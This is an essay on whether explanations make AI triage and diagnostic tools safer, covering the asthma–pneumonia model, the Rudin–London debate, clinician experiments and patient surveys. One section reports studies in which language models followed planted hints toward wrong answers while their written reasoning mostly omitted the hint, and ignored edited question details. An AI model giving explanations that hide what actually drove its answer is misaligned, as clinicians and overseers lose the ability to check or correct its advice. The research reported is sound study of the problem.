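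Heat maps are more useful for catching a model that relies on the wrong thing. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes how some models for detecting COVID-19 used the marker that shows a chest X-ray came from a portable machine. Staff tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the marker did help predict who would do badly, but it gives no information about the lungs. A reviewer who looks at several hundred maps before a hospital buys the software has a good chance of noticing this, much better than that of a doctor who sees one map during a night shift.

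### The asthma patients who seemed safe

Some models are simple enough to read directly. The four risks in the example almost fit a rule that a nurse could memorize. The odds start at 1 to 24, double for old age, and quadruple for low oxygen, which gives risks of 4%, 8%, 14% and 25%. The rule needs no separate explanation, because a reader can work out what it would do for any patient.

The best-known argument for such models comes from a US project in the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project tested models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One system produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

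The researchers showed this rule to the doctors, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk for people with pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that lowered their death rate.

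The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which had almost certainly picked up the same pattern. The team knew several ways to correct it for asthma but rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually intensive care and so looked safe to send home.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up values read from graphs, one for each of 46 inputs and one for each of ten pairs of inputs. Its area under the curve was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, a standard method that is much harder to read. The asthma pattern appeared again. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. The heart rate graph looked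 odd, so the researchers checked the data and found no recorded rates between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

The graphs only gave reason to suspect a problem with asthma. People who knew how hospitals treat these patients had to explain the pattern, and they could easily have missed a false pattern that matched their expectations. Repairing the model also requires judgment. An expert can redraw the asthma graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but the data contain few untreated asthma patients from whom to estimate the increase. If developers instead remove asthma and refit the model, related inputs such as wheezing may pick up the same pattern.

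The model accurately reflected the patients in its data. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) notes that the original version is right for a health insurer, which wants to know who will die under normal care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. The problem came from the outcome the developers chose to predict. The acuity tool that Levin and colleagues describe predicts intensive care or death, so patients who survived because of intensive care would have counted as high-risk. A hospital can ask what a tool predicts, and how past treatment affected that outcome, without examining the model.

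Readability also depends on how much time the reader has. A triage nurse with four minutes couldn't study the 56 graphs that a committee could study in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, and for each patient they displayed only the six that raised the risk most. For the user, this display is much like feature attribution, except that the contributions are exact.

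### Must high-stakes models be readable?

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that models used for high-stakes decisions should be interpretable themselves. In her view, a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that reproduced the model exactly would make the model unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when.

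An approximation can closely match a system's outputs and still misrepresent how the system produced them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists approximated its scores with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the approximation could match the scores even if COMPAS never used race.

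Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate. She finds little difference between simple and complex methods when the data consist of meaningful recorded facts. For example, a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Simple models leave less room for typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants have at least one error in their data. With eight inputs, the share would be about 8%.

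Rudin's argument for readable models applies well to acuity tools, which mostly use a dozen or so facts that a nurse has already recorded. It is weaker for scans and free-text notes, where complex models have a real advantage, although she thinks developers can make even image models partly readable. A hospital buying an acuity tool could ask the vendor how much less accurate a readable model would be on the same data. If the difference is tiny, the hospital has little reason to accept an opaque model.

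The philosopher Alex John London takes nearly the opposite view. According to Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, he argues that medicine often succeeds without knowing why a treatment works, and that demanding explanations could make systems less accurate and delay useful ones. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain. Careful testing on patients justifies using a drug, and *The Allure of Simplicity* describes London's position as an argument from consistency, meaning that medicine should judge models by the same kind of evidence as other treatments.

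This standard is strict. The CONCERN and SCREEN alarms arguably meet it because they have been through randomized trials, but acuity tools have not. Also, unlike a tablet, which contains the same drug in every hospital, Epic's newer sepsis model needed very different cut-offs in different hospitals. Anyone who uses London's argument to justify buying an unexplained tool therefore needs good evidence from patients, including local ones.

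Mattioli and Pelillo also describe replies to London. Christian Herzog argues that justified trust requires transparency and someone who is accountable, as well as accuracy. Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want medical explanations to meet scientific standards by offering causal hypotheses that researchers can test. But "age 8, oxygen 14" fails their standard too, because it contains no hypothesis about what is wrong with the man's lungs. Their reply is a better argument for developing causal models than for adding attribution charts to the models hospitals have.

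Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that the available methods are unlikely to achieve the usual goals of explanation when a doctor has to decide about one patient. They recommend rigorous testing on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere, and caution against requiring explanations for models in clinical use. According to a summary from MIT News, current techniques can describe broadly how a system works, but are unreliable or superficial for individual decisions. On this view, a hospital might use attributions from thousands of patients to audit a tool, but shouldn't use one patient's attribution to justify sending that patient to the waiting room.

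Defenders of explanations reply that an approximation can still be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can improve clinicians' understanding of how a system behaves, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes Babic and colleagues, who call what users gain "ersatz understanding" because users wrongly believe they understand the model better. Only experiments can settle whether clinicians make better decisions with explanations.

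Rudin and Ghassemi's group agree that explanations added afterward are unreliable for single decisions. Rudin would replace the model, while Ghassemi and colleagues would test it more thoroughly. The asthma case supports Rudin, because ordinary testing would have missed the problem. Asthma patients in other hospitals probably also went to intensive care and survived, so the model's predictions would have looked accurate there too. Reading the model first was cheaper and safer than running a trial in which the model decided whom to admit, which could have revealed the danger only by sending some asthma patients home.

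### Written reasons and what produced the answer

A language model can write reasons for its recommendation in ordinary sentences. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) took a typical approach by asking for both an Emergency Severity Index level and a short clinical justification in a single prompt. The model writes both in the same way, one likely piece of text at a time. The justification can influence the level only if it comes first, and even then the reader can't tell whether it did.

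*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's answer and reasoning can both be correct and complete even if the reasoning is unfaithful, meaning that it didn't cause the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that correct answers often had less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that an accurate tool's explanations show how it reached its recommendations.

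Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing what the model is given and asking again. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 medical exam questions. Adding a hint that pointed to a wrong answer led the models to choose that answer in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's mentioned it about half the time. In triage, a referral letter containing the words "probably anxiety" could act as such a hint. The software might assign low urgency because of the letter but cite only the patient's normal blood pressure in its explanation.

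In another test, the researchers deleted one step of the reasoning at a time, and only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because good reasoning often includes more than one sufficient reason. The 28-year-old with abdominal pain had a heart rate and a breathing rate over the limits. Deleting either one would leave her at level 2, though a nurse could truthfully cite both.

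Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed the questions instead, for example by replacing "acute" with "chronic" or altering the patient's age. In 11 openly available models, an average of 72.9% of these changes neither appeared in the written reasoning nor altered the answer. In one case, the question was about chronic mountain sickness, but the model's reasoning was still about the acute form.

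Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of the edited questions they checked. But the reasoning often ignored the change, which is worrying. The 11 models were small, with at most 14 billion adjustable weights, and their rates ranged from 26% to 96%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular product. Asking the models to reason first didn't make them more accurate, which suggests that they could answer these exam questions without doing so. Written reasoning may matter more on problems that a model can't solve in one step.

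Some researchers think that tests with hints are too harsh. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply whose title states that reasoning "can be faithful without hint verbalization". A hint may lead a model to reconsider a question and find a real argument for the new answer. If the model then reported the argument but not the hint, its explanation would be incomplete but not false. But the missing part may be what matters most to a nurse, who would judge the recommendation differently if she knew that it came from the referral letter.

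Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) go further in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, arguing that people should discourage asking models for reasons to show users. They point out that even a perfectly faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer, and that users often see only a summary of the reasoning, sometimes written by a smaller model.

But written reasons contain statements about the patient, which a nurse can check whether or not those statements led to the recommendation. If the software's stated reason for level 3 is that the man's oxygen is normal, but the probe reads 86%, she has found an error she might have missed if the screen had shown only a 3.

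## Whether explanations help clinicians judge the advice

An explanation gives a nurse something to check, but she still has to do the checking and draw the right conclusion. Researchers have tested how well clinicians do this, usually by showing them some advice that is wrong. Explanations made clinicians more accurate in some experiments, but there is much less evidence that they help clinicians reject wrong advice.

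### When clinicians ask for reasons

Clinicians often want reasons when they disagree with the software. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed 16 HIV care clinicians in South Carolina a mock-up of a tool that predicts whether a patient's treatment will stop controlling the virus. One clinician said they might open the explanation if the tool rated a patient high-risk and they thought the risk was lower, but probably not if they agreed with its rating.

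Some of the clinicians also wanted to act on the reasons. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transportation, they would work on that first. A feature attribution can't support this plan, because it doesn't show what would happen if someone drove the patient to the clinic. A clinician who saw an entry about injection drug use wanted to know how old the information was, a request that is much easier to meet. Dates would help a triage nurse too, since a psychiatric diagnosis from ten years ago has little bearing on today's chest pain.

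Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia. Six said the need for reasons depends on how complex the patient or the decision is. One nurse thought that assigning a bed needs little explanation, while telling pneumonia from another lung disease needs more. Two said the need depends on the clinician's experience, including a senior nurse who thought junior staff need explanations most. The study included only three junior clinicians, so its evidence on what juniors need comes largely from senior staff.

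The researchers also showed the group pairs of explanations that gave different reasons for the same alarm. Few participants minded the difference, and six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One nurse would take an alarm seriously even if "the explanation's not that great". But every alarm in the exercise was correct, so the study can't show whether a plausible explanation would have led participants to believe a false alarm. None of the 14 had used an AI-driven tool at work.

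Mao and colleagues interviewed 18 emergency nurses in Shanghai, ten of whom had used triage software. The nurse who complained about its unknown "judgment logic" wanted that logic explained before relying on the software. The researchers think that junior nurses may follow the software because they lack experience, while senior nurses hesitate to overrule it without clear rules about responsibility. Explanations might help junior nurses, but senior nurses already have their own judgment and mainly need to know that the hospital will back them if they overrule the software.

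### A model that mistook old age for pneumonia

In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time.

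The researchers had deliberately trained some of the models to be biased, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps revealed this bias by highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The table shows how each kind of advice changed the clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points.

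| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heat maps therefore recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The upper end of the interval is more than half the loss, so the study doesn't rule out a substantial benefit, but a hospital can't count on heat maps as protection.

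To benefit from the heat map, a clinician had to know what the colors meant, notice that they were in the wrong place, and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. A written reason, such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80", might have been easier to reject, but the experiment didn't test any.

### Laypeople and doctors with the same kinds of explanation

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested explanations by comparing four ways of presenting an AI's prediction about a skin condition: the prediction with a confidence level, and the same prediction with a heat map, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. The final version of this preprint appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

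In one experiment, 623 laypeople looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The table shows how much the participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, once they had the AI's help.

| What came with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
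| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped the most overall but did the most damage when the AI was wrong, because they made people follow it more often whether it was right or wrong. If people reacted the same way however often the AI erred, written explanations would give higher average accuracy than a prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Almost any AI worth using would meet that threshold, but average accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equal errors.

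The explanations rarely included invented signs. More often, they presented an ambiguous feature as conclusive. For example, when the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

The other experiment gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. A bare prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points and a written explanation by 17.7. Zewe's statement that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction" is true of the averages, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with the written explanation to 4.4 points better, and fewer than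 40 doctors received each kind of help. The result gives no reason to expect written explanations to make doctors more accurate than bare predictions do, but it doesn't show that they reduce accuracy.

Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy. The researchers credit the doctors' expertise, which *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, calls a "firewall". The doctors' low starting accuracy could also explain the result. They were right in about one case in nine, so they had few correct answers that wrong predictions could change, whereas the laypeople started at about 70%.

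Xu and colleagues tried to separate expertise from difficulty by giving the doctors' task to 320 medical students, and found the students more deferential. However, they counted people as deferential if they never got a case right when the AI was wrong, and each person saw only two or three such cases. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still be counted as deferential 78% of the time after seeing two such cases. The label therefore includes people who are bad at the task as well as people who defer, which makes it less surprising that the "deferential" participants did worse without help.

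The written explanations did have one advantage for doctors, whose confidence matched their accuracy much better with these explanations than without any AI (a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.08). A doctor who knows which of her answers may be wrong can ask a colleague about them.

### Radiologists and the format of the reasons

The most favorable result for written explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each from a medical journal's picture quiz. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a short answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis.

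Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's errors. The next table shows how often radiologists followed the model's advice, with ranges that depend on whether the explanation was correct.

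| Format | Model's own accuracy | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong advice much more often than those shown the ranked list, but about as often as those shown the short answer. The step-by-step group did better than the short-answer group because it got more correct advice and followed more of it. The percentages for wrong advice come from only four to seven cases per format.

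Because the model's accuracy varied with the format, Spitzer and colleagues also compared only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. In those cases, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. They point out that this comparison excludes cases in which the advice made the most difference. Another analysis, which adjusted for the model's correctness, still favored the reasoning. A hospital could reasonably prefer the step-by-step format on this evidence, but not on the grounds that it protects staff from the tool's mistakes.

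Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a ranked list of five possibilities can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. If a triage tool listed five likely causes of abdominal pain and left out ectopic pregnancy, a nurse might be less likely to think of it than if she had seen no list.

### What dermatologists looked at

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 skin images. They first saw the images with only the AI's prediction, and later with an explanation that named features dermatologists already look for and marked where they were.

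Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or about half an image per dermatologist. It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. They paid slightly more attention to the explanations than to the plain predictions, but disagreeing with the AI had a larger effect. With plain predictions, their eyes paused about 14 times per image when they agreed with the AI and 20 times when they disagreed. With explanations, the figures were 17 and 23. Experts seem to examine a case more closely when the AI contradicts them, whether or not it gives reasons.

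The gain is hard to attribute to the explanations, because everyone saw each image a second time when the explanation appeared. A group that saw the images twice with predictions but no explanations would have shown how much a second look helps. The dermatologists also disagreed with the AI slightly less often in the second round, in 95 of 753 cases, down from 109. If the AI was more accurate than they were, as it was on one of its two test sets, agreeing with it more often would have raised their accuracy even if nobody had understood an explanation.

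### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Hospitals need appropriate reliance, which means that clinicians follow the software when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong. Measuring how much clinicians trust a tool, or how often they follow it, does not show whether they reach the right answer.

One of these measures can improve while another gets worse. Suppose a triage tool makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. Nurses who override a recommendation make an error if it was right and correct one if it was wrong.

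| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 80 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Agreement with the tool | 84% | 93% |
| Correct final decisions | 86% | 89% |

Agreement and accuracy both improve, and the nurses would probably report more trust. But they now catch three of the tool's ten errors instead of six. If the three additional errors they miss involve patients with internal bleeding, and the six extra correct decisions only move patients between levels 4 and 5, the explanations have done harm.

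Real studies often report only part of this. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, an earlier experiment, found the gains named in its title, but Xu and colleagues cite the same group's work as showing no significant gain in accuracy. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a system that shows doctors how a patient's risk has changed and why. The 16 clinicians became more confident and found the work less demanding, but their accuracy stayed about the same. The Shanghai survey by Jiang and colleagues is even weaker evidence, because it linked understandable reasons to nurses' attitudes. Agreement with a system can also be misleading, since the nurses who often agreed with TriageGO might have done just as well without it.

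Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 clinicians. Only five measured attitudes, actions and performance together. Thirteen tested whether explanations changed performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

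### Why the experiments disagree

Expertise accounts for some of the variation, but less than the word "firewall" suggests. In Jackson and colleagues' review, nine studies found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. Experts tended to trust the software less. This protects them from its errors but also leads them to reject some of its correct advice, so distrust helps only if they are good at the task themselves. In Zhu and colleagues' study, senior clinicians searched the data for reasons to doubt the system, while junior ones used it to organize their own analysis.

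Whether the reader can check an explanation probably matters more than its format. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular edge can look at the edge and judge it. A layperson can look too, but doesn't know how irregular is too irregular, so the explanation only gives them a reason to believe the AI. Heat maps contain no statement that anyone could check. This account fits most of the results, though none of the experiments varied only whether the explanation could be checked. It fits Spitzer and colleagues' results less well, since their radiologists could check the reasoning against the scan and still followed about 30% of the wrong advice.

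In one study in the review, clinicians agreed with AI more often when its output was worded as an instruction than when it described the situation neutrally. A triage screen that shows "8% chance of critical care" might therefore influence nurses' judgment less than one that shows "assign level 2", though it also leaves them more work.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A nurse who has already chosen level 2 has to change her mind before she can adopt the software's 3. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians form their own view first. When doctors saw a written explanation before doing so, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher. That measure has the weakness described above, and the order did not significantly affect final accuracy for doctors or laypeople.

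Some evidence favors showing clinicians the advice before they make their own judgment. The only study of timing in Jackson and colleagues' review found that clinicians did better in this order. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy but late ones barely helped. In MARS-ED, doctors saw the score after making a plan and almost never changed the plan. People who have committed to a view seem to resist correct advice as well as wrong advice. Having nurses judge first is therefore a better choice when they are about as good as the tool than when the tool is much better.

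Another option is to have the clinician and the tool judge each patient separately, then combine their judgments. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this approach is more accurate. Suppose a nurse and a tool each catch 80% of critically ill patients and wrongly flag 15% of the others. If their errors are unrelated and a patient counts as urgent when either one flags her, together they catch 96% of critically ill patients but wrongly flag about 28% of the others. In practice, both tend to miss the same confusing patients, so the gain would be smaller. Still, neither judgment can lead the other into error, and no one has to read an explanation.

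### From an experiment to a triage desk

Few of these studies resemble triage. Of the 45 in the review, 29 used images or video, three included nurses, three concerned triage or risk assessment, and two took place in real clinical settings. Unlike an image, a patient at a triage desk can answer more questions and can get worse while the clinician decides.

Time is the most obvious difference. The step-by-step explanations for the radiologists averaged 189 words, which takes about 45 seconds to read, or nearly a fifth of a four-minute assessment. A nurse in Mao and colleagues' study described a series of pop-up windows appearing while they entered a patient's details. By the time they had finished, five or six more patients were waiting. In the one reviewed study that imposed a time limit, clinicians without AI became less accurate, while those with AI relied on it and kept up, which is an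 advantage only when the AI is right.

The AI also makes more errors in experiments than most hospitals would accept in a tool. It was wrong on one in six of the photographs shown to the laypeople and on about 20% to 35% of the radiologists' cases. Participants who keep seeing errors have more reason to stay alert than a nurse who has seen 100 seemingly sensible recommendations in a row, and she may never learn which of those were wrong. Only one study in the review followed clinicians over time, for two weeks, and none gave them feedback on their performance.

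The harm from wrong advice is therefore likely to carry over to triage. Jackson and colleagues found this harm in nine of ten studies. The benefits of explanations are less likely to carry over, because someone needs time to read and think about them. The most likely exceptions are short reasons that a nurse can verify within seconds by checking the patient, such as a low oxygen reading.

### A test with seeded errors

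A hospital can find out how its own nurses respond by testing them on past cases with some wrong recommendations mixed in, but it should never do this with live patients.

Suppose 40 triage nurses each work through the same 40 past visits on a copy of the tool's screen, which takes an hour at 90 seconds per case. Experienced clinicians have already agreed on the right triage level for each case. The tool's recommendation is right in 32 cases and wrong in eight. Each nurse sees the explanation for a random half of the 32 and a random half of the eight.

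The errors should be of kinds that the tool could really make, with the explanations it would really produce:

- A wrong reading. The patient's lips are blue, but the probe shows 96%, and the explanation cites normal oxygen.
- A missing fact. The nurse's notes mention a late period, but the software has no field for it.
- A false pattern. The software lowers a pneumonia patient's risk because she has asthma, and the explanation includes this.

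Explanations should help clinicians notice when advice relies on a wrong reading or a false pattern, but not when it is missing a fact. If the missing fact is a late menstrual period, a reassuring list of normal vital signs might even distract clinicians from it. A hospital that reports only one overall result would miss this difference.

A few more nurses should triage the same cases without any advice. If they usually get a case wrong too, the software's bad advice can't lower accuracy much on that case. This was the problem in Xu and colleagues' experiment with doctors. The most informative cases are those that nurses get right alone and wrong with the tool.

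The test would produce 320 decisions about wrong recommendations, half of them with an explanation. If the nurses corrected 80 of 160 (50%) without explanations and 104 of 160 (65%) with them, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 4 to 26 percentage points. The interval should be somewhat wider because decisions by the same nurse tend to be alike. A test of this size can detect a large benefit but not a small one. The hospital should also count how often nurses changed right recommendations to wrong ones and how many seconds the explanations added.

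The nurses should know in advance that some recommendations will be wrong, but not how many. This warning and the 20% error rate will make them more careful than usual, so the results will probably be better than on a real shift. A 5% error rate would be more realistic, but each nurse would then need 160 cases, or four hours, to see the same eight errors. Managers should get only the combined results, because nurses who fear blame may triage to protect themselves. It would also be worth holding some sessions at the end of a night shift, with a colleague who keeps interrupting.

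## What patients want to know and what they should be told

Most patients can't check an explanation the way a nurse can, but many still say they want one. In some studies, people preferred a system that explains itself to a more accurate one, while in others they overwhelmingly chose accuracy. Much of this disagreement comes from how researchers asked the question. Very little of the research concerns triage.

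### Two juries and four decisions

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) describes two citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who hear evidence for several days and then vote on a policy question. The juries met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, with 18 people in each. For each of four decisions, the jurors chose one of three AI systems. The most accurate system gave no explanation, and the one with a full explanation was less accurate than human experts. The table shows how the 36 jurors voted.

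| Decision | Full explanation, worse than experts | Partial explanation, as good as experts | No explanation, better than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donor kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with an offender | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two medical cases, jurors argued that accuracy would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. One said of the kidney match, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." They saw more use for explanations when someone could act on them. A rejected applicant could improve, and an offender could see what to work on or challenge a biased decision.

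A patient placed at level 4 has lost out to other people, as the rejected applicant did, and may have grounds to object. She could also die if the decision is wrong, as the stroke patient could. The juries' votes on stroke and kidneys therefore don't show how they would have voted on triage.

The evidence may also have influenced the jurors. In the medical cases, they heard from a kidney patient and a Stroke Association support worker, who spoke for the people affected. In the other two cases, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems. The organizers chose the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, without trying to match real products. If Rudin is right that readable models lose little accuracy on the kind of facts a triage nurse records, a hospital buying an acuity tool may not face this choice.

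### How the question changes the answer

The largest survey seems to contradict the juries. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70.2% of patients preferred explainable AI for a diagnosis. The survey covered 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. These patients may not be typical, because staff gave the survey to whoever was available and willing.

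The researchers describe this as a preference for explanation even if the system is less accurate. But the patients chose between "a high degree of accuracy" with a comprehensible decision path and "a higher accuracy" without one. Someone filling in a form in a waiting room could easily think the first option offered everything they wanted. The question gave no numbers and didn't explain what the lower accuracy would mean for patients. If patients had been told that the explainable system misses 15 strokes in 100 and the other misses five, they would have had to decide whether an explanation was worth ten more missed strokes in every 100, which is closer to what the juries discussed for five days.

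Conjoint surveys measure trade-offs more carefully. People choose between invented options that differ in several features at once, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters. *Patients' and dermatologists' preferences in artificial intelligence–driven skin cancer diagnostics* (Haggenmüller, Maron and colleagues, 2024) used this method. Among patients, explainability had a relative importance of 26.6% and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026).

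A feature's relative importance is usually the difference in appeal between its best and worst versions, divided by the sum of those differences for all features. It therefore depends on which versions the survey offers. Suppose patients in two surveys have the same values, and for both groups a full explanation adds 20 points of appeal and each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 2. If the options in the first survey range from 90% to 95% accurate, accuracy can add at most 10 points, and explanation looks twice as important. If those in the second range from 70% to 95%, accuracy can add up to 50 points and looks two and a half times as important as explanation.

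In a US conjoint study, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 adults to choose between pairs of imaginary visits in which AI diagnosed a rash. The table shows how much each feature of a visit raised the probability that people chose it.

| Feature | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
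| AI as good as a general practitioner, instead of worse | 19.1 |
| A clinician present | 18.4 |
| Training data representative of the US population, instead of no information | 11.9 |
| FDA approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |

Performance appears to matter much more than a clinician's presence partly because the comparison starts with AI that is worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would buy. Going from AI that matches a general practitioner to AI that beats a specialist added 13.4 points, less than having a clinician in the room did. The study didn't include explanations among the features, so it can't show whether people would give up an explanation for better performance or a clinician's presence.

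Accuracy also affects how people feel about systems that can't be explained. Hekler and Buettner cite a survey in which 76.6% of participants were uncomfortable with an unexplainable system that was 90% accurate. When accuracy was above 98%, 57.8% were still uncomfortable.

Patients probably want explanations when the drawbacks seem small, but give them up when told that more people would die as a result. A hospital can't learn much by asking patients whether they want explainable AI unless it also tells them how many more patients, if any, the explainable tool would miss.

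### Sorting patients is less popular than diagnosing them

*Patients' views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Baldus, Wiesmann and colleagues, 2026) did ask about triage. It surveyed 198 patients with brain or spine scan appointments at the university hospital in Aachen, Germany. The later version of the questionnaire, which 161 of them completed, asked where they favored AI. Support was 87.2% for diagnosis, 73.1% for treatment and 28.2% for triage. Most patients who approved of AI in medicine generally did not favor it for triage.

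The researchers write that more than three-quarters of patients refused AI in triage. That is slightly too high, because 28.2% favored it, which leaves 71.8%. Three-quarters is closer to the results for the separate tasks, where 25% favored AI for deciding the order of patients and 17.3% for selecting patients. Even 71.8% may overstate the opposition, because patients ticked the areas where they favored AI, and an empty box could mean either opposition or no opinion. On a separate question about AI in medicine, 36% answered "I don't know".

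The word "selection" may also have put people off. It could imply that a computer decides who gets treated at all, whereas an acuity tool recommends who goes first and a nurse decides. The questionnaire didn't cover acuity tools, and the patients had appointments, so none of them was waiting in an emergency department.

Still, the gap between diagnosis and triage is too large to attribute to wording. A diagnosis seems to serve the patient who gets it, while triage means weighing her needs against everyone else's. Baldus and colleagues suggest that patients are unsure how either triage or AI works. They cite a study in which about a third of respondents didn't know why some patients saw the doctor before others who had arrived earlier. Explaining triage to these patients may be more useful than explaining the software.

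### When patients learn that a clinician used AI

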